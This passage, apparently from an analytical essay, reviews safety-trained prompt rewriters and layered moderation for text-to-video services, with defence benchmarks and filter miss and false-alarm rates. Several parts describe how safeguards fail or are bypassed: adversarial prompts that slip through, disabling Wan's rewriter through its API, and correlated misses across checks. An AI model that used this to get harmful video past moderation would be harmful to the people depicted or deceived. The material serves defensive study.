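Here p_w is the preferred prompt and p_l is the rejected one. The rewriter in training is π_θ, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the first stage. Each fraction is the probability that π_θ writes a given prompt, divided by the probability that π_ref writes it. The factor β, which Cheng and colleagues set to 0.1, scales the difference, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. At the start, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If the rewriter becomes twice as likely to write the preferred prompt and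 half as likely to write the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63.

In VPO's training, a prompt has to pass the text check before it can win a comparison on video quality, so openly unsafe prompts aren't rewarded for attractive footage. But the training never checks the videos for harm, whereas POSI's training did check images. A prompt that reads as harmless but regularly produces violent video could still be preferred.

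### What the tests of VPO found

Cheng and colleagues tested the rewriters on 500 varied requests. GPT-4o judged whether each rewrite was unsafe, left out or distorted something, or was a refusal. All figures are percentages.

| Rewriter | Unsafe | Imprecise | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 with examples | 5.4 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o with examples | 2.4 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| VPO, first stage only | 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
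| Video feedback only, CogVideoX-2B | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Video feedback only, CogVideoX-5B | 1.2 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Full VPO, CogVideoX-2B | 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Full VPO, CogVideoX-5B | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.0 |

CogVideoX's official rewriting method, which uses GLM-4 with examples, produced 27 unsafe prompts out of 500. The full versions of VPO produced two or three. GPT-4o judged the prompts, but it also wrote and corrected VPO's training data, so its judgments may have favored VPO.

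The rows for video feedback alone matter most for anyone who trains a rewriter, because they show that training for better video undid some of the safety the model had already learned. In those versions, the second stage rewarded only video quality, and the rate of unsafe rewrites rose from 0.8% after the first stage to 2.0% with one generator and 1.2% with the other.

These rates amount to four, ten and six prompts, which would be weak evidence alone, but ratings of finished videos support the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues used human raters because GPT-4o often refused to judge the videos. The raters scored videos made from 200 T2VSafetyBench prompts on a four-point scale from completely safe to extremely unsafe. VPO produced completely safe videos considerably more often than the general-purpose language models did. The version with video feedback alone scored worse than the model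 from the first stage.

One plausible reason is that a model of viewers' preferences gives higher scores to vivid footage that shows what the user described, including the parts the rewriter learned to soften in the first stage. Whatever the cause, the same could happen to rewriters such as WanPE, whose later training has no term for harm. The effect may differ in size, because WanPE is rewarded for fidelity to the request, not video quality.

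Adding the text feedback did not make the videos worse. On MonetBench, a general test of video quality, CogVideoX-5B scored 3.77 with users' own prompts, 4.12 with video feedback alone and 4.15 with both kinds. VPO also improved the quality of video from Open-Sora 1.2, a generator it was not trained with. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the safety gains carried over to Open-Sora.

In one example from the VPO paper, a user asks in graphic terms for a dim hospital room full of badly injured patients. GLM-4's rewrite describes the injuries at greater length. VPO keeps the dim room but changes the scene to medical staff working calmly and carefully in clean surroundings.

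In a second example, a crowd pushes someone onto railway tracks as a train approaches. The version with video feedback alone keeps the harm, while the full version has a bystander pull the person back in time. The full version also specifies that the tracks are free of stains, which may be unwise because generators sometimes include what a prompt tells them to leave out.

### Rewriting as a separate defence

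VPO improves a prompt and makes it safe in one step. A service can also keep its usual rewriter and add a second one only for safety. T2VShield and TrajShield work this way, and neither needs access to the generator's internals.

*T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to rewrite prompts in four steps. The model describes what the prompt means and what the user seems to want, lists the risky elements with a remedy for each, rewrites the prompt, and checks the new version for remaining risks. To guide the model, the system retrieves similar harmful examples and safe counterparts from a pool of 717 harmful and 143 harmless examples. A separate detector then examines the finished video, so the results reflect both the rewriting and the detector.

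*TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on harm that develops over time. Its example is a prompt for two men in a heated argument in a car park. No word in the prompt is objectionable, but a generator that has to fill several seconds of video may well turn the argument into a fight.

TrajShield uses a language model to split the prompt into a fixed setting, a sequence of actions and the user's underlying aim. The sequence has a beginning, a middle and an end, and if the user has not described them all, the model predicts what would probably happen. It then gives each moment k three risk scores between 0 and 1. One is for harmful content at that moment (c), one for a harmful change from the moment before (t), and one for where the action is heading (p). The highest score counts:

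$$r_k = \max\left(r_k^{(c)},\, r_k^{(t)},\, r_k^{(p)}\right), \qquad t_r = \min\{k : r_k > \tau\}$$

The trigger point t_r is the first moment when the risk exceeds a threshold τ. If the risk never exceeds τ, the prompt goes to the generator unchanged. Otherwise, TrajShield keeps the setting and everything before the trigger point, and rewrites the action from there. For example, the two men might end up in a tense verbal standoff instead of a fight.

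The table gives the percentage of prompts that led to unsafe video. Liang and colleagues used 280 prompts that attackers had designed to get past safeguards, while Zou and colleagues used 700 undisguised unsafe prompts, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared.

| Defence | Generator | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2VShield | Open-Sora | 52.9 | 17.2 |
| T2VShield | Pika | 31.3 | 14.7 |
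| T2VShield | Luma | 28.7 | 14.2 |
| T2VShield | Kling | 75.5 | 9.1 |
| TrajShield | Pixverse 5.5 | 70.0 | 15.6 |
| TrajShield | Hailuo 2.3 | 68.9 | 18.1 |
| TrajShield | Kling 2.1 | 51.4 | 17.6 |
| TrajShield | Seedance 1.5 Pro | 69.9 | 18.3 |
| TrajShield | Veo 3.1 | 70.3 | 16.0 |
| TrajShield | Sora 2 | 90.7 | 20.9 |

TrajShield cut unsafe output from about 70% to 18% on average across the six generators. Human annotators, who rated videos from three of the generators, agreed closely with the automated judge. Sora 2's rate of unsafe output without TrajShield is surprisingly high for a service with filters at several points. The judge may have counted as unsafe some milder content that OpenAI's rules allow.

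T2VShield did less well in the tests of SafeCA, where 29.5% of prompts still produced unsafe video on Open-Sora.

Both papers suggest that asking a language model to make a prompt safe is not enough. When Zou and colleagues tried this on three generators, between 31% and 52% of prompts still led to unsafe video. Liang and colleagues tested T2VShield's components on Open-Sora and found that simple rewriting left the rate at 51.1%, hardly better than no defence. Adding step-by-step reasoning and retrieved examples lowered it to 29.7%, and adding the video detector lowered it to 22.4%. Better rewriting therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement over simple rewriting. The same complete system scored 17.2% in their main test.

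The protection also depends on the choice of language model. T2VShield left 33.6% of prompts unsafe with a small Qwen model as its rewriter, but fewer than 20% with GPT-4o or DeepSeek. With TrajShield on Kling, the unsafe rate for gory prompts ranged from 16% to 42% across five language models. A company that picks a cheaper model to gain speed could lose much of the protection.

Zou and colleagues also removed TrajShield's stages one at a time, again on Kling. Without the final stage, which does the safe rewriting, 64% of prompts for harmful sequences of actions produced unsafe video, compared with 28% with no defence at all. They take this as proof of how much the final stage contributes. It could also mean that running a safety rewriter without its final stage is worse than having no defence, perhaps because the generator then receives a more detailed description of the action with the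 dangerous part left in.

The evidence is thinner for video of real people. For prompts about public figures, TrajShield reduced unsafe output from 84% to 10% on Veo and from 92% to 22% on Sora, but only from 24% to 22% on Seedance. Liang and colleagues left out some prompts about particular political figures for legal and ethical reasons. VPO's instructions list many kinds of sensitive content, but not the use of someone's likeness.

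### The dispute over silent rewriting

Users can tell when a service refuses a request, but they may not notice when a rewriter changes it. VPO's instructions call for only the finished prompt, with no note about what has changed. Most services do not show the rewritten prompt either, so a user who asked for the hospital scene would receive a calm ward and might blame the generator. A film-maker depicting the aftermath of an air raid would lose the subject of the shot, possibly after paying for several attempts.

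Another objection is that softening a plainly abusive request gives the person who made it a harmless video without a warning, and the service may lose evidence of the attempt.

Supporters can reply that editing a prompt without telling the user is a product decision and has little to do with rewriting itself. TrajShield already identifies when a prompt becomes risky and what has to change, and a service could show the user both. The method in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), which revises a prompt after examining the image it produced, has the model explain its decision in one or two sentences. A service could display that explanation, let the user choose between the edited prompt and a refusal, and keep the original request for its records.

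An exact account of each edit helps people who are trying to find out what the system misses. A short notice that the service changed the prompt for safety reasons would give honest users most of what they need while revealing much less. Hiding the change entirely is hard to defend when the rules allow the request. For clear abuse, refusing seems better than producing a softened video, so a rewriter that never refuses needs a separate check that does.

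### Lost meaning and needless edits

A rewriter can also lose details that have nothing to do with safety. In Cheng and colleagues' test, fewer than 5% of VPO's rewrites were imprecise, but on PEBench, a benchmark for rewriters by Shao and colleagues, VPO scored only 62.8 out of 100 for fidelity to the request. Shao and colleagues had removed sensitive political content and personal information from their test set, so safety edits probably explain little of the loss. Length is a likelier cause, since half of PEBench's text-only requests are longer than about 237 tokens and VPO's target length is about 100 words.

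The obvious remedy is to edit fewer prompts. TrajShield edits a prompt only if it detects a risk. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) describes a system that rewrites only the prompts it has classified as unsafe, with different instructions for different kinds of risk. The system uses a rewrite only if it passes a second safety check.

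Selective editing seems to protect ordinary requests. Zou and colleagues ran 300 harmless prompts through TrajShield and measured how well the videos matched them. The score hardly changed on Pixverse (0.719 to 0.717) or Sora (0.715 to 0.716) and fell slightly on Veo (0.717 to 0.701). But these prompts described everyday activities. The test didn't include the difficult cases, which are requests that sound dangerous but are allowed, such as a war report, a surgical training video or a crime drama.

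Outright refusals are easier to count. GPT-4o refused to rewrite 13 of Cheng and colleagues' 500 requests, and GLM-4 refused six. Language models sometimes refused requests that were merely odd, such as "20 - 11 coins = 9 coins". VPO refused none, which is a real advantage, but a rewriter that never refuses can still soften many requests needlessly. If it turned a permitted battle scene into a parade, over-refusal statistics would not include the case.

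Rewriting can also get a request accepted by a generator that refuses too much. Wu and colleagues wrote 20 prompts that both DALL-E 3 and Midjourney rejected. After POSI rewrote them, DALL-E 3 accepted 18 and Midjourney accepted 19. A safe rewriter should achieve this if the new images are harmless, but acceptance by a filter does not prove that they are.

Rewriting works less well for harmless prompts. In *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of how often image generators refuse such prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash reworded them to make them more acceptable. Refusals fell somewhat, but Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro still refused more than 40% of the prompts in the categories tested. The rewording also often changed the meaning, for instance by replacing a sensitive word with a vague euphemism. If a generator's filter is too strict, its developer would do better to fix the filter than to reword prompts.

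### Users who skip the rewriter

A safe rewriter does not stop misuse by people who bypass it. Shao and colleagues bypassed Wan3.0's rewriter in their experiments by disabling prompt enhancement in its online API.

The provider of a hosted service can deal with this fairly easily by letting users turn off the rewriting that improves their prompts while keeping the safety step on for everyone. Separate defences such as T2VShield and TrajShield suit this arrangement better than VPO, which combines the two jobs. If the safety step comes first and an ordinary rewriter then expands its output, the expansion may put back the kind of detail that the safety step removed, so the provider needs to check the final text too.

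Supporters of relying on the base model point out that people who download the weights can skip the rewriter, and there is no good reply to this. But a safe rewriter most benefits people who never meant to make anything harmful, and they have little reason to skip it. It also makes casual misuse somewhat harder.

### What the field rewards

VPO's main lesson is that safety has to be part of what developers train and measure. PEBench, which appeared in October 2026, shows how far current practice is from that. Shao and colleagues built it so that developers could compare rewriters quickly without generating any video. They sort its 24 criteria into three groups:

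- Semantic fidelity (nine criteria) covers whether the rewrite keeps the requested style, subjects, actions, dialogue, sound, camera work, lighting, setting and on-screen text.
- Internal consistency (six) covers whether characters, events, timing, space, physics and sound fit together.
- Directorial creation (nine) covers how well the rewrite plans the video, from shots, camera and editing to lighting, sound and performance.

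None of the criteria measures harm. One of them, core-intent focus, penalises additions that distract from the request, but a violent detail that suits the scene would pass.

The table shows how some of the tested systems scored, out of 100, on the 500 text-only requests. SCMaPR is a rewriter that checks its drafts against each requirement in the request.

| Prompt | Semantic fidelity | Directorial creation |
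|---|---|---|
| Original request, not rewritten | 100.0 | 33.6 |
| VPO | 62.8 | 33.1 |
| Prompt-A-Video, CogVideoX version | 56.5 | 29.7 |
| SCMaPR | 87.9 | 49.2 |
| LTX-2.5's enhancer | 71.2 | 57.7 |
| H3-Context-IR | 67.3 | 76.7 |
| WanPE, largest version | 74.9 | 79.0 |

VPO scored 95.1 for internal consistency, the highest of any rewriter, but it did no better than the unrewritten request on cinematic direction. A developer choosing a rewriter from these results would have little reason to pick VPO, the one with explicit safety training.

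VPO's low score does not show that safety training made it a poor director. Prompt-A-Video, from the same period, scored even lower, though it also learned from video preferences and lacked VPO's text-level checks for safety and accuracy. VPO's instructions ask for a single short paragraph and tell the model to ignore requests about sound and video length, both of which PEBench takes into account. The results give no reason to think that a developer could not add VPO's text feedback to a newer rewriter such as WanPE, though nobody appears to have tried.

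PEBench's scores agree well with expert rankings of the prompts and of the videos made from them, so developers have good reason to train rewriters to score well on it. Doing so could discourage safety edits, because PEBench's fidelity criteria count an omitted or substituted action as a fault even when safety requires the change. VPO's accuracy principle makes an exception for such changes. Under PEBench's criteria, GLM-4's version of the hospital scene would probably score higher for fidelity than VPO's.

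## The view that checks must cover the whole service

A service can be unsafe even if its prompt rewriter was carefully trained. Users may upload harmful images, the generator may produce an unacceptable clip from an acceptable prompt, and someone may later pass off a harmless clip as news footage. People who favour a layered defence want the provider to act at each of these stages, by limiting access, checking what users submit and what the generator makes, marking the videos and looking for misuse afterwards.

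Several companies that host video generators describe their safeguards this way. Runway, which sells video generation to film-makers and brands, promises "safeguards at every layer". One attraction is that the provider doesn't have to know where a harmful detail came from. Blood in a clip may come from the user's request, the rewriter or the seed, and a check on the finished video can catch it in each case.

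Some misuse also cannot be detected when a video is generated. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) gives the example of a protest scene, which is ordinary creative work until someone presents it as footage of a current event. No filter can detect a claim that has not yet been made, but a viewer's report or a mark that shows the video's origin may help once the clip is circulating. OpenAI thought it neither practical nor advisable to prevent every problem of this kind in advance.

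### The first Sora

When OpenAI launched the first Sora in December 2024, a language model rewrote users' prompts, partly to improve the video and partly to enforce the rules. It removed the names of public figures, gave people specific attributes and described branded objects in generic terms. Other rewrites applied when a user asked for the style of a living artist.

OpenAI used other safeguards alongside the rewriter. Only adults could use the service, and at first only a small, closely monitored group could upload images or videos of people. The moderation classifier that OpenAI offers to outside developers checked text, images and video. The company also blocked listed words and used customised GPT models to look for deceptive content and other people's intellectual property. These models received the upload, the text and the output together, so they could detect combinations that broke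 the rules. They could run during the time it takes to generate a video, without making users wait longer.

Further classifiers sampled the finished video, at two frames per second for child safety and one per second for election deception. If they found a violation, the service could block the video before the user saw it. Videos that passed carried metadata about their origin and, by default, a visible watermark. Paying users could download a copy without the watermark, which OpenAI allowed after hearing from artists who had tested the service. Staff could also search for a video to check whether Sora had made it.

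It is less clear which version of the prompt the filters check. OpenAI writes that its evaluations applied classifiers to "transformed prompts" or to finished videos, which suggests that the text filter checked the rewritten prompt, at least in tests. OpenAI does not say whether the live service also checked the user's own words. The rewriter removed public figures' names, so a check on the rewritten prompt alone could not detect that someone had asked for a politician.

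Before the launch, outside testers in nine countries made more than 15,000 generations and found gaps in both the input and the output filters. OpenAI then tuned the filters and published a few results. For nudity and suggestive content, the input checks stopped 97.25% of violating samples and the whole system stopped 97.59%. In a test of about 500 synthetic prompts, the filter for deceptive election content caught 98.23% of the cases it should have caught, and about one in nine of its flags was wrong.

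### Sora 2, from access to reports

OpenAI withdrew the Sora product on April 26, 2026, about a month after publishing its last account of the safeguards. Until then, Sora had one of the best-documented layered defences of any video generator. The withdrawal notice does not mention the API.

The first layer of checks controlled access. OpenAI let people in by invitation at the start, excluded children under 13 and applied stricter limits to anyone it believed to be under 18. The early restrictions on uploads were also part of this layer.

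The second layer examined prompts and uploads. If a text or image classifier flagged the prompt, the service did not generate a video. By then, OpenAI had also made its rules stricter than those for still images, because Sora's output was more realistic and added motion and sound.

The third layer examined the finished video, mainly in case someone had got past the input checks. One part looked for child sexual abuse material. Another was a model that OpenAI had trained to reason about its content policies, using pictures as well as text. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that the service also blocked attempts to imitate living musicians or existing music. Thresholds were stricter for videos made from photos of real people, and stricter still if those people looked young. They were also stricter for the public feed than for private creation. A separate consent feature let people control the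 use of their own likeness.

OpenAI attached metadata recording the origin of generated videos, following an industry standard called C2PA. It also kept image and audio search tools for tracing videos that had lost this metadata or had no visible watermark.

The last layer dealt with what users did with the service. Automated scans of the feed supplemented user reports and human review. OpenAI told users when it took action against them and let them respond.

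To measure the output checks, OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts and ran them through a version of the generator without the usual refusals. It counted how many unsafe videos the checks stopped and how many harmless ones they let through. The table gives both results as percentages, with the second converted into the share of harmless videos blocked.

| Category | Unsafe videos stopped | Harmless videos blocked |
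|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04 | 3.80 |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.40 | 2.40 |
| Self-harm | 99.70 | 5.40 |
| Violence and gore | 95.10 | 3.00 |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.52 | 1.33 |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82 | 0.89 |

The self-harm checks stopped almost all self-harm videos but also blocked more harmless videos than any other category's checks, which is consistent with OpenAI having set a particularly cautious threshold for self-harm. The table covers only the output stage. OpenAI did not publish a rate for the prompt checks or for the two stages together, so outsiders cannot calculate from these figures how much the prompt checks added.

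These rates also look much better than what outsiders found. In Zou and colleagues' tests, about 91% of undisguised unsafe prompts produced unsafe video on Sora 2. The difference in rules may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it, and the two tests used different prompts and judges. A provider's own evaluation measures how well its filters enforce its own definitions on examples it chose.

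### Which text other services check

Runway's *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes a simpler basic process. The company scans the user's prompt and any uploaded image or video, generates the clip if they pass, then scans the clip and either blocks it or shows it to the user. For live video, Runway has designed a faster version that checks frames during the stream. According to its usage policy, Runway combines automated systems with human review of inputs and outputs, and users can appeal by email if they think they were wrongly suspended. Neither document mentions a prompt rewriter, so it is unclear from them whether Runway uses one and, if so, whether it checks the rewritten prompts.

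The safeguards may also depend on how a customer reaches the generator. Cloudflare's *Gen-4.5*, a documentation page for using a Runway model through Cloudflare, includes a sample request for a press conference that sets the moderation threshold for public figures to "low", presumably the more permissive setting. A business making political satire may have a good reason to use this setting, but a description of Runway's own app may not apply to every product built on its models.

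Google runs a prompt rewriter alongside its filters. It has documented safety filters for Veo that can block the prompt or the finished video, a setting that controls whether the generator may depict people, and an invisible watermark called SynthID. Google does not appear to have said whether the prompt filter checks the user's words, the rewritten ones or both, so a customer who gets a refusal can't tell whether the problem was in the request or in something the rewriter added.

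NVIDIA has disclosed more about Cosmos, a family of downloadable models that generate video for training robots and self-driving cars. The paper that accompanied the first release in January 2025 describes one guardrail for text and another for video. The text guardrail combines a list of blocked words with a language model trained to recognise unsafe requests. In the code for that release, it checks the user's prompt before the rewriter expands it, then checks the expanded version. The video guardrail classifies frames as safe or unsafe and pixelates every detected face larger than 20 by 20 pixels.

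Because NVIDIA blurs every face, it doesn't have to work out whose face it is or whether that person agreed. The blurring does little harm to someone training a warehouse robot, but a film-maker needs the actors' faces to be visible.

| Service | Checks the original request | Checks the rewritten prompt | Checks the finished video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora (2024) | Not stated | Yes, in evaluations | Yes |
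| Sora 2 | Checked "input prompts", version not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Runway | Yes | No rewriter mentioned | Yes |
| Veo | Checks prompts, version not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Cosmos (2025 release) | Yes | Yes | Yes, and blurs faces |

Cosmos is the only one of these that clearly checks both versions of the prompt. It is also the only one whose checks a user can delete, because the whole system runs on the user's own computer. Under the licence for the first release, anyone who disabled the guardrails lost the right to use the model.

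Users of hosted services, by contrast, cannot remove the checks, but outsiders have to trust that the checks cover the text the generator actually receives. A provider could disclose this with very little risk, since an attacker who knows that it checks both the original and rewritten prompts still doesn't know how to get past either check.

### A version from researchers

*CineOrchestra* (Girish, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that follows something close to a shooting script. Each person or object gets a tag, a description, an optional reference image and a list of actions with start and end times. The script also includes timed instructions for the camera and the transitions between shots. Most of the researchers work at Snap, the company behind Snapchat.

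Their method makes it easier to put a particular person into a particular scene, and they acknowledge that people could use it to portray others without consent, to fabricate harmful scenes involving minors or to produce disinformation on a large scale. They recommend that any deployed system combine four measures:

- consent verification and watermarking
- rules for reference images that block public figures and known minors
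- prompt filters for sexual, violent or politically deceptive content
- gated release of the weights, with logs for investigating abuse

The recommendation includes gated weights and logging, two measures that providers' accounts tend to leave out. Gating the weights stops people from running the model without filters, at least until someone leaks a copy. Logs can help investigators after a harmful video appears, but they also reduce users' privacy by recording what they make.

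The proposal is about whole systems, so it is surprising that it omits a check on the finished video. A scripted format makes such a check more useful, because entries that each look acceptable can be harmful in combination. One line might place a man at the top of a staircase, another might have a woman reach towards him, and a third might have the camera follow a fall. A prompt filter would have to read the whole script together with the reference images, and it still could not check how the generator rendered the scene.

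Girish and colleagues tested how faithfully the generator follows the script, not any of the four measures. The recommendation shows that researchers who build these tools also want safeguards at several points, but it isn't evidence that the combination works.

### How much a second check adds

The usual argument for layers is that a harmful request has to get past all of them. Take some illustrative numbers. A service receives 1,000 unsafe requests, its prompt check misses 10% of them, and its output check misses 20%. The share that gets past both is

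$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{prompt misses}) \times P(\text{output misses} \mid \text{prompt misses})$$

If the two checks' misses are independent, the output check works as well as usual on what the prompt check let through. For example, if the prompt check passes 100 unsafe requests and the output check misses 20% of the resulting harmful videos, 20 reach users.

But the last term in the equation can be anywhere between 0 and 1. All 100 get through if the output check misses the same cases as the prompt check, and none do if it catches every case the prompt check misses. The two miss rates are therefore not enough to predict how well the checks work together.

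The results for the first Sora suggest that overlap can be a serious problem. The input checks missed 2.75% of the violating samples for nudity and suggestive content, and the whole system missed 2.41%, so the later checks stopped only about 12% of what the input checks missed. At that rate, about 88 of the 100 requests in the example would have reached users.

This is a weak basis for a general estimate. OpenAI used about 200 samples per category, so the two figures differ by roughly one sample. Some prompts that passed the first check may also have produced harmless videos, which the output check was right to allow. Liang and colleagues' tests of T2VShield were a little more encouraging, with the video detector stopping about a quarter of the unsafe videos that remained after rewriting.

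Independent checks with the miss rates in the example would stop 80% of the remainder, and neither result is close to that. A likely reason is that providers often build their checks from similar parts. OpenAI used the same moderation classifier on the inputs and outputs of the first Sora. A classifier that misses a certain kind of abuse in a description may well miss it in a picture too.

A provider that checks both the original request and the rewritten prompt has two layers, but both layers check text about the same scene, probably with the same classifier. I expect them to miss more of the same cases than a text check and a check on frames or sound would.

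Supporters of layered defence can answer that a provider should combine different kinds of checks, such as a text classifier and a model that analyses the soundtrack, and should publish the miss rate of the whole system as well as of each part.

### False alarms add up

Most requests to a video service are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate affects many people. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are unsafe and a prompt check wrongly blocks 3% of the other 999,000, or about 30,000 harmless requests. If it catches 900 of the unsafe ones, it blocks about 33 harmless requests for each unsafe one.

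A second check usually makes this worse. When either check can block a request, a harmless request has to pass both. With independent errors and a false-alarm rate f for each of n checks, the share of harmless requests blocked is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

For two checks at 3%, this comes to 5.9%, or about 59,000 requests. The next table compares ways of combining checks, using the same illustrative million requests and assuming independent errors. In the last row, each check misses 20% of unsafe requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

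| Arrangement | Unsafe requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt check alone | 100 | 29,970 |
| Prompt and output checks, either can block | 20 | 59,041 |
| Prompt and output checks, both must agree | 280 | 899 |
| Two more lenient checks, either can block | 40 | 19,880 |

The last row is the best argument for layers, because two lenient checks let through fewer unsafe requests than the single strict one and also block fewer harmless requests. But this advantage depends on the two checks making their errors independently. If they missed exactly the same cases, they would let through 200 unsafe requests, twice as many as the strict check alone.

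Published false-alarm rates are in the same range as the one in the example. Runway's *Foundations for Safe Generative Media* reports that the company's own moderation model caught 88% of harmful material and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the rest. The best outside service it tested caught 79% and wrongly flagged 5.6%. Runway's other figures imply that roughly one in ten items in its test data was harmful and that nearly 80% of its model's flags were correct. If only one in a thousand items were harmful, about 3% of the same model's flags would be correct.

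False alarms also affect some users more than others. For the first Sora, OpenAI wanted to reject realistic images of children but allow drawings and cartoons of them. In a test of almost 5,000 images, its classifier caught 1,555 of the 1,589 images of realistic children. It wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 images of realistic adults, 7 of 965 of fictitious adults and 323 of 1,050 of fictitious children. Most users would hardly have noticed, but someone animating a children's story could have had nearly a third of their images rejected.

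### The objection from over-refusal

Critics complain that layered defences make video services unreliable for legitimate work. The UChicago Data Science Institute's *Moderation at the Crossroads* describes an analysis of more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in generative AI tools. Users generally thought the tools blocked obvious abuse well, but fiction writers complained about blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories. People who post on Reddit about moderation are more likely than others to have had trouble with it, so the posts show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how often.

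Mistakes waste more in video than in text because each attempt takes time and often money. In *Omni Flash video generation is currently not usable*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user objected to paying for blocked generations without a useful explanation or an automatic refund. The user called this censorship and argued that artists need predictable systems.

Runway's written rules used to leave film-makers similarly unsure. Its March 2026 usage policy prohibited "graphic violence" and gore, with no stated exception for fiction. A director planning a sword fight could not tell from the policy how much violence was allowed.

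According to gen-ai.news' *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026), a summary of a Runway post with the same title, Runway clarified in November 2026 that it accepts sword fights, gunfights and horror as part of mainstream storytelling. It kept its limits on sexualised minors, non-consensual scenarios and graphic gore without context. It also gave users a more structured way to report when the filters block something acceptable or allow something harmful.

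The change supports the critics' complaint that moderation had been too strict or too inconsistent for genre work, but it is less clear how much the filters changed. According to gen-ai.news, Runway aimed to bring its written rules closer to what its systems already allowed, so some film-makers may have gained clearer rules without getting more scenes accepted. The summary gives no rates of wrongful blocking before or after the change.

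Supporters of layered defence can reply that Runway relaxed a rule without removing a layer. Over-refusal depends on what the rules prohibit, where the provider sets its thresholds and what happens after a flag. A service can immediately block suspected child sexual abuse material, where even 33 false alarms for each correct one may be acceptable. If it is unsure about a sword fight, it can send the scene to a slower, more accurate check. It can also allow a scene in a private project but keep it out of the public feed, as OpenAI could do with its stricter thresholds for the feed. A service with only one filter has to settle all these cases with a single decision.

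If the rewriter, rather than the user, added the offending detail, the provider can rewrite the request again, ideally at its own expense. To do this, it has to know which check flagged the problem.

The reply is convincing only if providers measure both how often they block legitimate work and how often they let harmful videos through. User reports help, but people are more likely to report a blocked project than a harmful video they made on purpose, so relying on reports alone would tend to make providers loosen their filters too far. OpenAI's paired rates for Sora 2 are a better example to follow, especially if providers add results for the prompt checks, the whole system and the kinds of legitimate work their filters most often block.

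## Does rewriting make harmful video easier to produce?

The three views disagree first about whether rewriting adds any risk. If it adds none, a company can reasonably spend its safety budget on the generator and its filters. Rewriting could add risk in three ways:

- borrowed skill, where a user with harmful aims gets competent direction without knowing how to direct
- added detail, where a harmless or ambiguous request gains something unsafe
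- changed wording, where a prompt check reacts differently to the rewritten text

For a request x, the chance that a harmful video reaches the user is

$$P(\text{delivered harm} \mid x) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, a(x, y)\, h(y)\, m(y)$$

As before, π_θ is the rewriter and h(y) is the chance that the generator makes a harmful video from prompt y. The chance that the prompt checks let the request through is a(x, y), and m(y) is the chance that the output filter misses a harmful video made from y. Borrowed skill and added detail raise the risk by producing prompts with a higher h(y), while changed wording affects a(x, y). These effects can offset each other. For example, a rewrite that describes an injury vividly may be more likely to produce gore but also easier for a text classifier to catch.

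### How much rewriting helps film-making

The best measurements of what a current rewriter contributes come from WanPE. Zhu and colleagues tested it on 249 requests that annotators had written for videos of 5 to 30 seconds. Each system made one video per request. Sixty experts in screenwriting, directing, cinematography and related fields then compared the videos in pairs, making about 11,000 comparisons. They saw the user's request but not which system had made which video, and the left–right order was random. For each pair, they could prefer one video, call both good or call both poor. A system's score out of 100 is

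$$S = 100 \times \frac{N_{\text{win}} + 0.5\, N_{\text{both good}}}{N}$$

where N is the number of valid comparisons involving that system. The table compares Wan3.0's generator with and without WanPE.

| Length | Original request | With WanPE | Gain in points | Estimated chance that WanPE wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 46.08 | 56.74 | 10.66 | 58% |
| 10 seconds | 33.63 | 49.91 | 16.28 | 63% |
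| 15 seconds | 30.59 | 49.43 | 18.84 | 63% |
| 30 seconds | 9.38 | 60.24 | 50.86 | – |

The last column, which is easier to interpret than the scores, estimates how often the rewritten version would beat the original request in a direct comparison, counting ties as half a win. The estimates come from the paper's Bradley–Terry ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opponents. At 15 seconds, WanPE would win about five times in eight. This is a clear advantage, but the original request still often produces a video that experts like as much or more.

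The jump at 30 seconds is harder to interpret because a score depends on which systems are being compared. The shorter tests included five commercial systems and three smaller versions of WanPE, and videos made from the original request beat some of the weaker systems fairly often. At 30 seconds, the only rivals were WanPE and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, which scored almost the same, so some of the 50.86-point jump probably comes from stronger competition. Even so, a score of 9.38 means experts rarely thought the unrewritten version was good, which makes sense if a one-line request leaves the generator to plan half a minute of action.

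Rewriting also helped people who had already planned their shots. For videos of 5 to 15 seconds, WanPE added 13.45 points for requests that specified individual shots, compared with 16.97 for those that described a sequence of events and 18.55 for those that gave only a general idea. Someone who can write a shot list may still not know what kind of text the generator handles best.

Users do not need a specialised rewriter to get much of this benefit. Zhu and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite requests under instructions that eight experts had refined over 27 versions. The original requests scored 23.05, Gemini's rewrites 39.49 and those from an early version of WanPE 49.86. Gemini therefore achieved about three-fifths of WanPE's gain, although few users would put that much work into their instructions.

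WanPE's plans also worked with other companies' generators once GPT-5.4 had converted them to the right format. LTX-2.5 scored 21.11 with its own enhancer and 35.56 with WanPE. MiniMax's H3 scored 35.92 with H3-Context-IR and 41.09 with WanPE. These comparisons are with rival rewriters, so they do not measure how much WanPE improves on a raw request. But they suggest a good rewriter can make many generators more useful, including some whose developers didn't help build it.

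### From film-making to harm

Zhu and colleagues used ordinary requests, such as a scene where a boss overhears an intern complaining late at the office, or one where a wandering monk fights off thugs with a bamboo flute. The scores therefore measure how much rewriting helps with film-making. They are only indirect evidence that it would help someone make a deceptive video.

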